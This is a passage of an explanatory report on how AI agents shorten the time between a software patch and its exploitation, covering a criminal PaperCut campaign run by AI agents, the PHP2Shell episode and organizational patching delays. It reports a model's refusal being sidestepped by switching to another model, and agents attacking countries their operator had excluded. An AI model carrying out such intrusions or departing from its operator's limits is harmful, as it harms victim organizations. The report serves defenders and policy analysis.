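The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different models and different definitions of success. For the JavaScript packages, just triggering the flaw counted as success. But the cheap, quick results all come from software whose code the agent could read and whose flaws are fairly simple to exploit. An attacker who needs only one exploit can pick that sort of flaw, and a hospital can't choose which of its programs will have the next one.

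### When a rumor is enough

The programmer whose account Schneier relayed was Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 his fellow developers posted a security fix for discussion, as open-source projects do. They would normally discuss it for a few days and release it within a week or two. Madhavapeddy wrote in a post, which Willison quotes, that his website was receiving suspicious requests within about ten minutes of the fix being posted.

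Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public code. That is plausible, but scanners constantly check every website for common mistakes, so some of those requests might have come anyway. His test, in which agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, is better evidence. Claude Fable had refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The refusal by one company's model therefore gave the project little extra time.

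Other cases suggest that people with similar tools find similar flaws. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The same article says that a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw lasted only hours because outsiders had independently found and published the same kind of flaw. Willison reported that in October, a video of an attack on PHP helped people build exploits sooner, even though it didn't fully explain the attack.

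A rumor lets the attacker start before the flaw is disclosed and skip comparing the old and new code, although the agent then has to search more of the program.

### Adding up the minutes

The attacker's total time is the sum of the stages:

total = noticing + understanding the patch + building the exploit + finding targets + launching

Suppose the thief's program notices the Frontdesk patch after one minute. An agent needs five minutes to compare the versions and infer the missing check, and another 15 to build and test an exploit. Finding clinics that run Frontdesk takes five more, and the first attack begins a minute later.

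1 + 5 + 15 + 5 + 1 = 27 minutes

These figures are all plausible. Weiss and Khayet's system did all its analysis and building in 10 to 15 minutes, less than the 20 allowed here. With a language model's help, Anand had a working exploit half an hour after downloading the fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites. But he has more than ten years of experience, he did it only once, and he stopped when the exploit worked.

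The sum is only as short as its longest stage. If the patch is for a phone's operating system, and building the exploit takes the 14.3 hours that Shehada and Qian measured, the total becomes:

1 + 5 + 858 + 5 + 1 = 870 minutes

That is 14½ hours. Making the other four stages instantaneous would save the attacker 12 minutes.

The thief can list the clinics that use Frontdesk long before its patch is released, or while the agent works on the exploit. That removes the five minutes for finding targets, so the first attack comes after 22 minutes. Using more agents also speeds up the launch, since each can attack a different clinic. Ezra and Zhang wrote that the PaperCut campaign in September compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

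Adding more agents helps much less in the middle stage, because each step depends on the result of the one before, and an agent can't use a crash that it hasn't yet produced. Some of the time is also spent waiting. In one 30-minute run in *CyberBinGym*, a single command that analyzed the two versions of the program took almost eight minutes, and it would have taken just as long with ten agents.

What several attempts do improve is the chance that one succeeds. On 20 of the *CyberBinGym* flaws, GPT-5.6 built an exploit in 11.7% of single runs. With three runs per flaw, at least one succeeded for 25% of the flaws. If every flaw had been equally hard, three runs should have given about 31%:

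1 − (1 − 0.117)³ ≈ 0.31

The shortfall suggests that the agent fails on some flaws every time, so running it a hundred times would help less than the formula predicts. An attacker also can't save time by having the model think less. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 cost $2 per flaw instead of $31, but it exploited none of the 20 flaws, compared with five at the highest setting.

Many agents working on *different* flaws are a greater danger. Someone who sets them on a whole month's patches gets the first exploit as soon as one agent exploits the easiest flaw, which took an hour for the Firefox component. Weiss and Khayet counted about 130 new CVEs a day in 2025. If only one in a hundred had been as easy to exploit as Frontdesk's, attackers would have had more than one such flaw a day.

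### The test machine and the clinic

In an experiment, the agent attacks a known version of the software, can restart the machine after a crash, and has no security team watching it. Real clinics run different versions with different settings, and some are behind a firewall.

Wijayadi and colleagues measured part of this difference by taking the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilding them with common protections switched on. The agent still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. The protections probably account for only part of that drop. The researchers had picked those 20 programs because the agent had succeeded on them once, and an agent that succeeds in a minority of its runs would have failed on some of them the second time even without the protections.

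Given enough time, agents can also build reliable attacks. Shehada and Qian ran their exploits 170 times on fresh virtual phones, and the median exploit worked nine times out of ten. On real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 attempts succeeded. But Pixel phones are much alike, so attacking them reliably is easier than attacking the servers of a few thousand clinics, which vary more.

How reliable an exploit must be depends on what the attacker wants. A spy targeting one hospital may get only one try, and a crash could reveal the attempt. A thief who will take anyone's records can use a much less reliable exploit, because one that works on only 5% of 4,000 clinics still gets into 200 of them. So an exploit written in 30 minutes could do a lot of damage when used widely, even if it is too unreliable to use against a chosen target.

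### How good is the 30-minute forecast?

For simple flaws in software whose code is public, 30 minutes from patch to first attack is realistic with the models of 2026. It may already have happened without anyone recording it. Each stage has been that fast in some experiment or attack, but no published case shows all the stages happening that fast in a row on the same flaw.

AI would have to improve much more before 30 minutes was a realistic forecast for serious flaws in general. The time needed to build a phone exploit would have to fall from 14.3 hours to about 15 minutes, or halve nearly six times. That isn't absurd, given how quickly the models have improved. Of 18 Firefox flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could trigger two and Opus 4.8 could trigger 11. Mythos Preview then triggered 13 in about half the time Opus 4.8 had needed for its 11. But these results concern crashes. Most of the hours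 go into turning a crash into control, and there is little evidence yet on how fast that time is falling.

The sum also leaves out the attacker's delay in starting. The agents in the PaperCut campaign went from an empty workspace to the first victim in less than four hours, but the operator started them four days after the flaws became public. A criminal may be busy with another target, or may never have heard of Frontdesk. Frameworks like the one Google found would remove that delay, because they start work whenever a patch appears. If many attackers adopt them, the actual patch window will shrink toward the technical minimum.

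### When the clock starts too late

Thirty minutes after disclosure means little if the attacker already has an exploit, because the attacker noticed the flaw, understood it and built the exploit before day 0. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, and that 97 of them were zero-days.

Open-source software has a less obvious version of the same problem. Mozilla publishes repairs in Firefox's public code before it releases the updated browser, and the median gap was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. They estimate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit within an hour of the repair's publication, 18 days before users could install it. Measured from the release, as in the Frontdesk example, that patch window is minus 18 days. Even a user who installed every update within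 a minute would have been exposed for those 18 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which for a program like Firefox probably helps more than getting users to install updates faster.

Quick patching still matters after an early attack, because usually only a few attackers exploit a zero-day at first. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also describes the work of Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the number of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. A clinic that patched on the first day would have been too late to stop the original attackers, but it would have been protected before most of the others attacked.

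## What happened when flaws in PaperCut and PHP became public?

In the second half of 2026, attackers targeted serious flaws in PaperCut and the programming language PHP, and their actions can be followed almost hour by hour. One attacker waited four days before starting, then used AI agents to break into a PaperCut print server in less than four hours. Somebody tried to exploit the PHP flaw four days before its patch came out. Millions of attempts followed, but reports of successful break-ins came only about a week after the patch.

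### The PaperCut campaign

Organizations use the programs PaperCut NG and PaperCut MF to manage printing and charge for it. Those that run either program on their own Windows server usually connect it to the system that stores user accounts, and by default the program has very broad rights on the server. An attacker who breaks into the print server is therefore well placed to take over the rest of the network.

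PaperCut disclosed two vulnerabilities on Thursday, August 27. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a worldwide network of decoy machines, was already tracking a server that had been attacking other companies' products since early July. The attacker using it, who probably speaks Russian, began attacking PaperCut on Monday, August 31.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the project began |
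|---|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its advisory | – |
| August 31, 14:45 | The operator's project begins with an empty workspace and downloads of the old and patched versions | 0 |
| 15:18 | First list of possible targets | 34 minutes |
| 15:55 | Comparison of the two versions, and first tests of exploits | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 16:05 | A prompt asks the operator for permission to continue | 1 hour 20 minutes |
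| 18:40 | First break-in, in Australia | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 19:15 | The target list now excludes 28 countries | 4½ hours |
| 21:00 | Full control of the Australian victim's network | 6¼ hours |
| September 1, 08:30 | Mass attack begins | 17¾ hours |
| September 1, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems compromised | 32½ hours |
| September 2, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in | 49 hours |

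The widely repeated "under four hours" is correct, but the attacker already had servers, a collection of free hacking tools and a list of countries left over from earlier campaigns. The work also included a search for exploits that other people had published, so the agents may not have relied on the patch alone.

Building the exploit took only part of those four hours. Seventy minutes after the start, the agents had compared the two versions and were testing exploits on patched and unpatched servers. Much of the remaining time went to finding targets and rehearsing. A tool found 462 possible victims by 16:10, and the list had grown to 1,005 addresses by 16:26. The attacker also built a practice network with eight invented users.

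The most quoted figure, 11 organizations in 26 seconds, describes the start of the mass attack the next morning. The agents broke into 78 organizations in the first hour, compared with about 1,500 if they had kept up that pace. By the end of the day, nearly 15 hours later, the total was a little over 223 systems. The attack was probably faster at first because many agents started at once on targets that the operator's tools had already checked. The burst shows how little warning the first victims had, but it is much less useful for estimating how many networks one attacker can break into in a day.

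In all, the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organizations, but not all of them. Nearly half of the systems, 204, belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut more than who the attacker was targeting.

GreyNoise reports that the agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out programming tasks, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in place of OpenAI's own. OpenAI can make its own models refuse to attack a stranger's server, but it has no such control over a DeepSeek model used in its software. Some accounts describe the model as cheap and open-weight. That is probably right, since DeepSeek publishes its main models for anyone to download, but GreyNoise gives neither the version nor the cost.

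### What the operator did and what the agents did

The operator chose the product and the day, gave permission when the software prompted for it, and decided which countries to spare. Hundreds of agents then carried out the mass attack. They broke into servers, collected login details within a minute of the launch, and continued through the day. When a bug interrupted the work on the afternoon of September 1, the system found and repaired it automatically.

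It is less clear who did what in the hours before the first break-in, because GreyNoise attributes most of those steps to "the adversary", which could mean the person, the agents or both. A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, examined files recovered from the project and concluded that AI had assisted throughout the development and management of the campaign, well beyond writing code. The files carried the state of the work from one session to the next, including what had failed and what to do next, so an attacker could stop and resume later without having to remember where things stood. But a person still had to direct the system at PaperCut, so the AI did not think up and run the attack alone.

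The agents also compromised systems in countries the operator apparently wanted them to avoid. The list of 28 excluded countries included Russia, China and Zimbabwe. Criminals often spare countries whose police could reach them or whose governments tolerate them. Of the 440 compromised systems, 20 were in eight of the excluded countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil.

GreyNoise interprets this as agents departing from their instructions, but concedes that it doesn't know why they did. Errors in locating the targets could also explain it. The operator's tools assigned each target to a country by looking up its internet address in a downloaded database, and such lookups are sometimes wrong. An agent could have followed the list and still attacked a South African school that the database placed in Britain. In either case, the operator did not fully control whom the agents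 attacked.

### What the break-ins led to

After breaking into a print server, attackers usually try to get a *domain administrator* account, which controls the computers and user accounts on an organization's Windows network. At a high school in the United States, the agents went from the first break-in to full control in seven minutes. Their fastest time anywhere was five minutes.

But they managed it at only 12 organizations, about 3% of those GreyNoise named. (The true number may be 13, because GreyNoise's timeline places the first in Australia, but its count by country includes none there.) The agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems, and more sensitive secrets, such as stored system passwords, from 147. GreyNoise saw gaps of several days between a break-in and any follow-up, so some victims may have escaped the last step only because the operator didn't get round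 to them.

Ordinary defenses stopped the agents in some places. At least one target was behind a filter from the internet company Cloudflare that inspects web traffic before it reaches the server, and the attack on it failed. In some other networks, the agents gained full control through two flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched.

GreyNoise could not tell whether the operator meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell access to other criminals. It worked with incident-response companies to warn the victims. The confirmed damage is several hundred break-ins and many stolen logins, with no known ransom or public leak.

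### How the PHP flaws came to light

PHP is far more widespread than PaperCut. About 70% of the world's websites use it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. In October 2026 its developers patched two critical vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Security researchers named them PHP2Shell, after the *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands.

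Headlines credited AI with finding the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that frontier AI, in this case its GPT-5.6 Sol model, had found them before attackers did. But people had already come across one of the two flaws in 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

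The developers did not fix it then. Each possible repair could have broken existing websites, created new ways to crash a server, or forced changes in many add-ons written by other people. Nobody knew how to use the mistake to take control of a server, and the few programmers who understood that part of PHP were busy with other work. So work on the repair stopped and restarted for months.

In August 2026, a review by AI companies made the problem urgent, presumably by showing that the mistake could be exploited, which the 2024 audit had not done. Software projects keep long lists of known bugs that look harmless, and AI can apparently make some of them dangerous without finding any new ones.

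The flaw was also difficult to exploit. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, explained in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that the flaw occurred when a request ran out of its allotted memory at exactly the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker has to make the memory run out at that moment on a server whose settings and traffic are unknown.

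### How the embargo broke

The developers prepared the patches under an embargo. They reserved CVE numbers for the two flaws on October 12 and told some of the companies that distribute PHP, so that they could have repaired versions ready for the release. Telling more companies makes a release smoother but also makes a leak more likely.

The PHP embargo was broken on October 21, more than six hours early according to Mowshowitz. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the foundation blamed Chainguard, which sells ready-built, secured copies of open-source software. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, described shipping fixed builds early. A forum user also confessed to breaking the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.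 The user had not known of any restrictions and admitted that the move had "clearly backfired in a pretty wild fashion".

Shipping a fixed build early helps the customers who receive it, who may be protected hours before everyone else. But anyone who gets the build can compare it with the old version to look for the flaw, while most of the world's websites still have no patch to install.

Attackers noticed the leak quickly. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count of attacks on the company's decoys, records the first related scan at 08:37 UTC on October 21, about five hours before the CVE entries appeared. The scanning program's identifier included the name PHP2Shell and the number of one of the flaws, so its author evidently knew about the leak.

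After the disclosure, PHP's developers brought the release forward. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes it as a day early, so the two measures of how early it was must be based on different deadlines. One developer, Daniel Scherzer, published the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

### The day of the patch

The patches covered four current versions of PHP, but the flaws went back to version 5.4, released in 2012, and many servers run versions too old for these standard patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired package and how to tell whether it had been installed. A person who rents a website may never have chosen PHP, and a company may have it inside a product it bought for another purpose.

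Rather than wait, some companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday, Greig reported, citing a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the Netherlands' main roads and waterways. Banks in Japan also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

Switching off a website removes the danger completely while the site is down, but it also denies the public access, as an attack might have done. Most of these sites could probably have stayed up for another day while their owners patched, since reliable attacks had not appeared, but nobody could have known that on October 21. A critical flaw was public, scans for it had already begun, and experiments had given no reason to expect attackers to need a week.

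### When the first attack came

Several news reports said that attackers had been exploiting the flaws for days before the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported "initial attempts" on October 17, and InfoQ described the flaws in its headline as already under attack. The source for both accounts was Amazon, which runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot.

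Amazon's own summary, by its security chief, CJ Moses, is more modest. It describes one exploitation attempt, on a decoy, on October 17. That was four days before PHP released the patch and the details together, and well before the leak. The request came through a commercial service that hides a user's address.

So someone outside the group preparing the patch, or someone inside it acting without permission, knew enough to try the attack while the flaw was still secret. That person could have found the flaw independently with an AI model, as the reviewers did. One attempt on a decoy shows that the embargo had failed in at least one place, but not that there was a campaign or a victim.

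The attempt also complicates the argument about Chainguard. If an attacker was already at work on October 17, every further day of secrecy left websites exposed to that attacker without a patch. That would be a reason to release the patch to everyone earlier. It is a weaker reason to release it to some customers first, because everyone else would remain exposed to the old attacker and to all the new ones.

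### Attempts and break-ins

Server owners following the news that week could have read accurate reports that attackers had made millions of attempts and that no attack had worked. The table lists the main events in order, with times counted from the patch's release at about 14:00 UTC on October 21.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Relative to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| October 17 | One attempt on an Amazon decoy | 4 days before |
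| October 20, 21:57 | First request resembling an exploit on an OffSeq decoy | 16 hours before |
| October 21, 08:37 | First scan on a GreyNoise decoy | 5 hours before |
| October 21, 16:21 | A second method of attack reaches OffSeq's decoys | 2½ hours after |
| By October 26 | 35 successful attacks on a researcher's decoys | Within 5 days |
| October 28, 05:14 | First successful attack on a GreyNoise decoy | 6½ days after |
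| October 28 | News report of break-ins at real organizations | 7 days after |

The second and fourth rows come from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq. The company's decoys only imitate a PHP server, so no attack on them could succeed. The decoys recorded nine addresses in the first 48 hours, and one of those sent 269 requests. Large totals can mislead, because a single person repeating one method can add hundreds of "attempts".

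By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked so far, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws "more complicated than expected to exploit". By October 28, GreyNoise's decoys around the world had recorded 209,276 attempts. The company confirmed two successes, both by the same attacker against machines GreyNoise had deliberately made vulnerable. Most decoys cannot be exploited, so these figures do not give a success rate.

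SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, 171 of which had moved from probing to sending code for the server to run. The busiest hour of the whole episode had come that morning. Adel Karimi, of the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 attacks that took control of a decoy, though he had set it up to be unusually easy to exploit.

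Jake Knott, of the security company watchTowr, described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning that researchers everywhere had put paid AI models to work on it. When asked whether anyone had managed to reliably attack any server they liked, Knott firmly said no. Another company, Trail of Bits, had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under normal load, but it kept the exploit private.

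### Known damage from PHP2Shell

It is doubtful that the first widely reported victim was attacked through PHP2Shell. On October 23, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaw, but it withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in that way. The agency may well have been broken into, since the retraction concerned only the method. Investigators can easily connect an unrelated intrusion to a flaw when everyone is looking for its victims.

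On October 28, Corvin (2026) published a more specific report, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. According to Corvin, China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had entered a network connected to the US government. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so an attacker who takes one over can keep a hidden way in. These firewalls presumably had PHP in their own software, and their owners might not have thought of them as PHP servers.

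Unit 42's retraction is a reason to treat a single news report with some caution. If the report is right, the known attacks look more like careful espionage than the sweep through millions of websites that people feared. Spies have reason to stay hidden, so other victims may be discovered later. For ordinary website owners, the clearest known harm in the first week came from the shutdowns and the emergency work.

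### Compared with 24 hours and 30 minutes

Organizations had at most about four days, from Thursday to Monday, to patch PaperCut before the first attack. That period included a weekend, but an organization that patched on Friday was safe from this attacker. Nearly all the victims had until Tuesday morning. GreyNoise timed only one attacker, and another may have been quicker. If anyone was exploiting the flaws before PaperCut disclosed them, the attacks began before organizations knew they needed to patch.

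But the attack took less than 24 hours once it began. If the operator had started when the advisory came out, the same work would have produced a first victim within four hours and the mass attack within 18. Organizations had four days only because the operator chose to start later. The PaperCut case therefore supports Wong's figure of 24 hours as the time attackers need, although the actual time was four times as long.

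This campaign gives less support to the forecast of 30 minutes. The first break-in took nearly four hours, and the agents needed more than an hour just to compare the versions and begin testing exploits. Some of their time went to work on targets and rehearsals that a prepared attacker could have finished beforehand. Even so, the slowest parts of the campaign would have to become several times faster for an attack to take half an hour.

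The length of the patch window in the PHP case depends on which attack marks its end. It was minus four days if measured to the first attempt Amazon recorded, and up to five days if measured to the first confirmed success on a decoy. An owner who patched on the second day would have been too late by the first measure and well ahead by the second. The date that matters to that owner is when attacks begin to work on real servers, but the public record is least reliable about that date.

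PHP2Shell also contradicted the 30-minute forecast. The flaws affected most of the web and were widely reported, and people with the strongest models had a strong incentive to be first. Yet days later, the only known exploit that did not depend on favorable conditions was one that Trail of Bits kept private. This is consistent with the slow laboratory results for memory errors.

We can't learn much about the typical flaw from either case. PaperCut became famous because the attack succeeded hundreds of times, and PHP because so many websites depend on it. Most published flaws have no known attack, so anyone who estimated the usual patch window from these two would be relying on the flaws that attackers wanted most.

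They also can't show how much time AI saved, because nobody repeated the PaperCut campaign with skilled people and ordinary scripts. People using such scripts had already attacked large numbers of servers in earlier years. The agents' speed is well documented, but a human team might also have found its first victim on that Monday. A small team would have had more trouble matching the next two days, when one operator's agents worked through hundreds of different networks and adjusted to what they found in each.

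## Why do organizations take weeks to install a fix?

PaperCut's customers had about four days between the patch and the first known attack, and few large organizations patch that fast. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of break-ins by the telecom company Verizon, found that in 2025 the median time to remove a flaw completely was 43 days, even for flaws that attackers were already using. Installing a patch usually takes minutes, but organizations spend much of the remaining time waiting for people, suppliers and a time when the system can be off. The number of flaws is also growing faster than organizations can deal with them.

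### Twenty days in a hospital group

The hospital group in the Frontdesk example installed its patch on day 20. Suppose it runs Frontdesk on 40 servers. The time might have gone like this:

| Step | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the patch | 1 day | Software that matches advisories to the group's programs |
| Finding the affected servers | 2 days | Software, if the group's inventory is complete |
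| Ranking the flaw's urgency | 1 day | Software, for part of the judgment |
| Testing the patch | 5 days | Automatic tests, though suppliers also have to answer |
| Getting approval | 4 days | A quicker decision by people |
| Waiting for a permitted time | 7 days | A service that keeps running during the update |
| Installing and checking | 1 night | Software |

On day 1, someone on the security team reads the advisory and several dozen other advisories. Finding the 40 servers takes longer because the group's equipment list includes only 34. A supplier set up the other six at a clinic the group bought last year. A scanner can search the network for them, but it may miss a program inside another product. Many owners of PHP discovered this in October.

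Automated tests can book a thousand fake appointments in Frontdesk overnight. But Frontdesk also exchanges data with the group's patient records system, and the maker of that system won't support the new version until its own engineers have tried it. If the group installed the new version before then and the connection failed, receptionists could lose the day's appointments.

The approval board meets weekly and includes people from the departments that depend on online booking. They ask who will be on duty and how to undo the change. The patch then waits for the monthly maintenance night, because every server has to restart and the clinics need online booking during the day. A scan the next morning shows that two servers never restarted and still run the old version.

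If software did the first three steps instantly, it would save four days of work, but the group would still install the patch on day 20 because it would wait for the same maintenance night. On average, monthly maintenance delays a patch by about 15 days, since the patch could be ready at any point in the month.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) relayed Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process can go when it depends on human judgment, permitted times and approvals. Organizations can beat that limit for a single flaw because most have an emergency route that skips the weekly meeting. The hospital group could have used it to patch Frontdesk in perhaps three days. But the same few people handle every emergency, so they can't use that route for dozens of flaws a week.

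### Scanners, furnaces and old mail servers

A hospital usually can't patch the computers inside its scanners and infusion pumps itself. The manufacturer has to check that the device still measures or doses correctly with the new software, and some devices need a visit from a technician. US regulators generally don't require a new approval for a routine security patch, so the hospital is mostly waiting for the manufacturer. Scanners also stay in use for ten years or more, often after patches for their operating systems have ended.

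Factories and power plants have fewer chances to stop their machines and install a fix. The computer that controls a furnace may run without a break until the next planned shutdown, which can be a year away. Stopping early reduces output, and restarting some chemical processes is dangerous. An operator may reasonably decide that leaving a flaw unfixed on a machine with no internet connection is the smaller risk.

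Government offices often depend on programs so old that nobody is left to write a patch, and even widely used products eventually stop getting patches. On December 7, 2026, CISA added a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server to its list of flaws under attack and gave federal agencies three days to act, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days on the Patchless Exchange Zero-Day* (2026). Microsoft had a mitigation but no patch yet. Organizations running the 2016 and 2019 versions will never get a patch because Microsoft no longer supports those versions.

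Slower patching doesn't necessarily mean more break-ins. Attackers got in through a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the method. The share was 38% in manufacturing but only 20% in health care, perhaps because many medical devices sit on internal networks that an attacker has to enter some other way first.

### Nine days or 43

CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* notes that Verizon's figures cover more than 13,000 organizations. The figures concern flaws on CISA's list, which are the ones organizations have the most reason to fix. In 2025 organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organizations fully fixed and leaves out the other three-quarters or so.

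Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, and gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to removing it. This is probably lower than Verizon's figure because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon seems to measure the time until an organization has fixed its last machine. If the hospital group patched 38 servers on day 9 and the other two on day 43, Qualys's method would give a median of nine days and Verizon's would give 43.

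Qualys's nine-day median held steady in 2025, but the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, organizations still had 35% of the cases open, compared with 27% the year before. They had therefore closed about 343 million cases by then, nearly 60% more than the year before, but the number still open had more than doubled, from 80 million to 184 million.

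Some of that growth may come from Qualys's customers scanning more machines. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools won't close the gap without automatic repair. Qualys sells automatic repair and so benefits from that conclusion, but Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, also thinks organizations have reached a limit. "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible," Pinto said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

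The same article quotes Verizon's finding that organizations at their best fix 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection. Many attacks start within that week. The figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, comes from the security company Rapid7. The share is much lower in VulnCheck's longer list of attacked flaws, probably because that list includes more obscure and older ones.

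A late patch is still worth installing. In *2026 DBIR AI as Catalyst*, a post on the Verizon report, jcmunera pointed out that the chance of seeing another attack on a listed flaw drops by roughly half at 30 days. An organization that finishes patching on day 43 was exposed during the most dangerous weeks, but the risk of later attacks is still considerable.

The data for all these patching times ends in November 2025, before the hacking models of 2026 appeared and the number of new flaws surged. The next Verizon report will be the first to show how organizations coped.

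### CISA's new deadlines

Until 2026, US federal agencies had 14 days to fix a newer flaw on CISA's list and six months to fix an older one. SecurityWeek noted that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. On June 10, CISA replaced those rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) said it did so partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

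The new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give total or only partial control of the machine. CISA publishes the last three answers for every flaw, so an agency only has to determine which of its machines outsiders can reach. That still requires a complete and current list of its machines.

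Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| On CISA's list, and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not on the list, but outsiders can reach the machine, and an automated attack would give total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws on the list, and some that are not | 14 days |
| Lower risk, such as partial control of an internal machine | 60 days |
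| "No" to all four questions | Next system upgrade |

The check for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove anyone who has already used the flaw to get in. An agency may get more time to patch a machine if it disconnects the machine from the internet, and less if CISA adds the flaw to its list.

The deadlines took effect on December 7, after agencies had 180 days to prepare. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's first-week figure supports that doubt, although few of the organizations it studied had a three-day deadline.

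The rules also depend on a patch being available. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, called three days "extremely aggressive" but noted that agencies with "severe difficulty" installing a patch can contact CISA, which gives those with old systems some flexibility.

Even a short deadline can fall well after the patch. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until Thursday, October 29, to deal with the PHP flaws. The deadline came eight days after PHP released its patches and one day after GreyNoise recorded the first successful attack on its decoys, so an agency could have met it and still acted too late.

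### More than 100,000 flaws

According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by November 13, 2026. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next day, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, so about 40,000 must have arrived in the next ten or eleven weeks, at more than twice the earlier rate.

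Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in reported vulnerabilities to people searching code with AI. Some of the longer-term growth is because the CVE program now lets more organizations assign CVE numbers.

Microsoft's monthly releases show the same surge. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) gives the totals for July to September, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives the October figure, and *The December 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) gives the December figure.

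| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| July | 570 |
| August | about 620 |
| September | about 972 |
| October | more than 1,400 |
| November | 1,090 to 1,252 |
| December | 1,329 |

Four publications gave different counts of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed in November. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, counted about 1,090, Krebs counted 1,093, and Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, counted 1,235. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) gave the highest count, 1,252. The higher totals may include flaws in other companies' components or ones that Microsoft had already fixed earlier in the month. On any of these counts, 2026 is far above normal. Childs puts the year's total at just over 6,600, compared with a previous record of 1,250 in 2020.

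A Windows computer gets its monthly fixes in one package, so nobody has to install 1,252 patches separately, but an organization can't take only the fixes it needs. According to Krebs, attackers were already using only one of November's flaws, which was in Outlook. An organization in a hurry to fix a single flaw may have to accept hundreds of other changes at the same time, any of which might break a program it depends on.

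### Finding the 1.4%

VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4% despite the flood. For 100,000 flaws, that is

0.014 × 100,000 = 1,400

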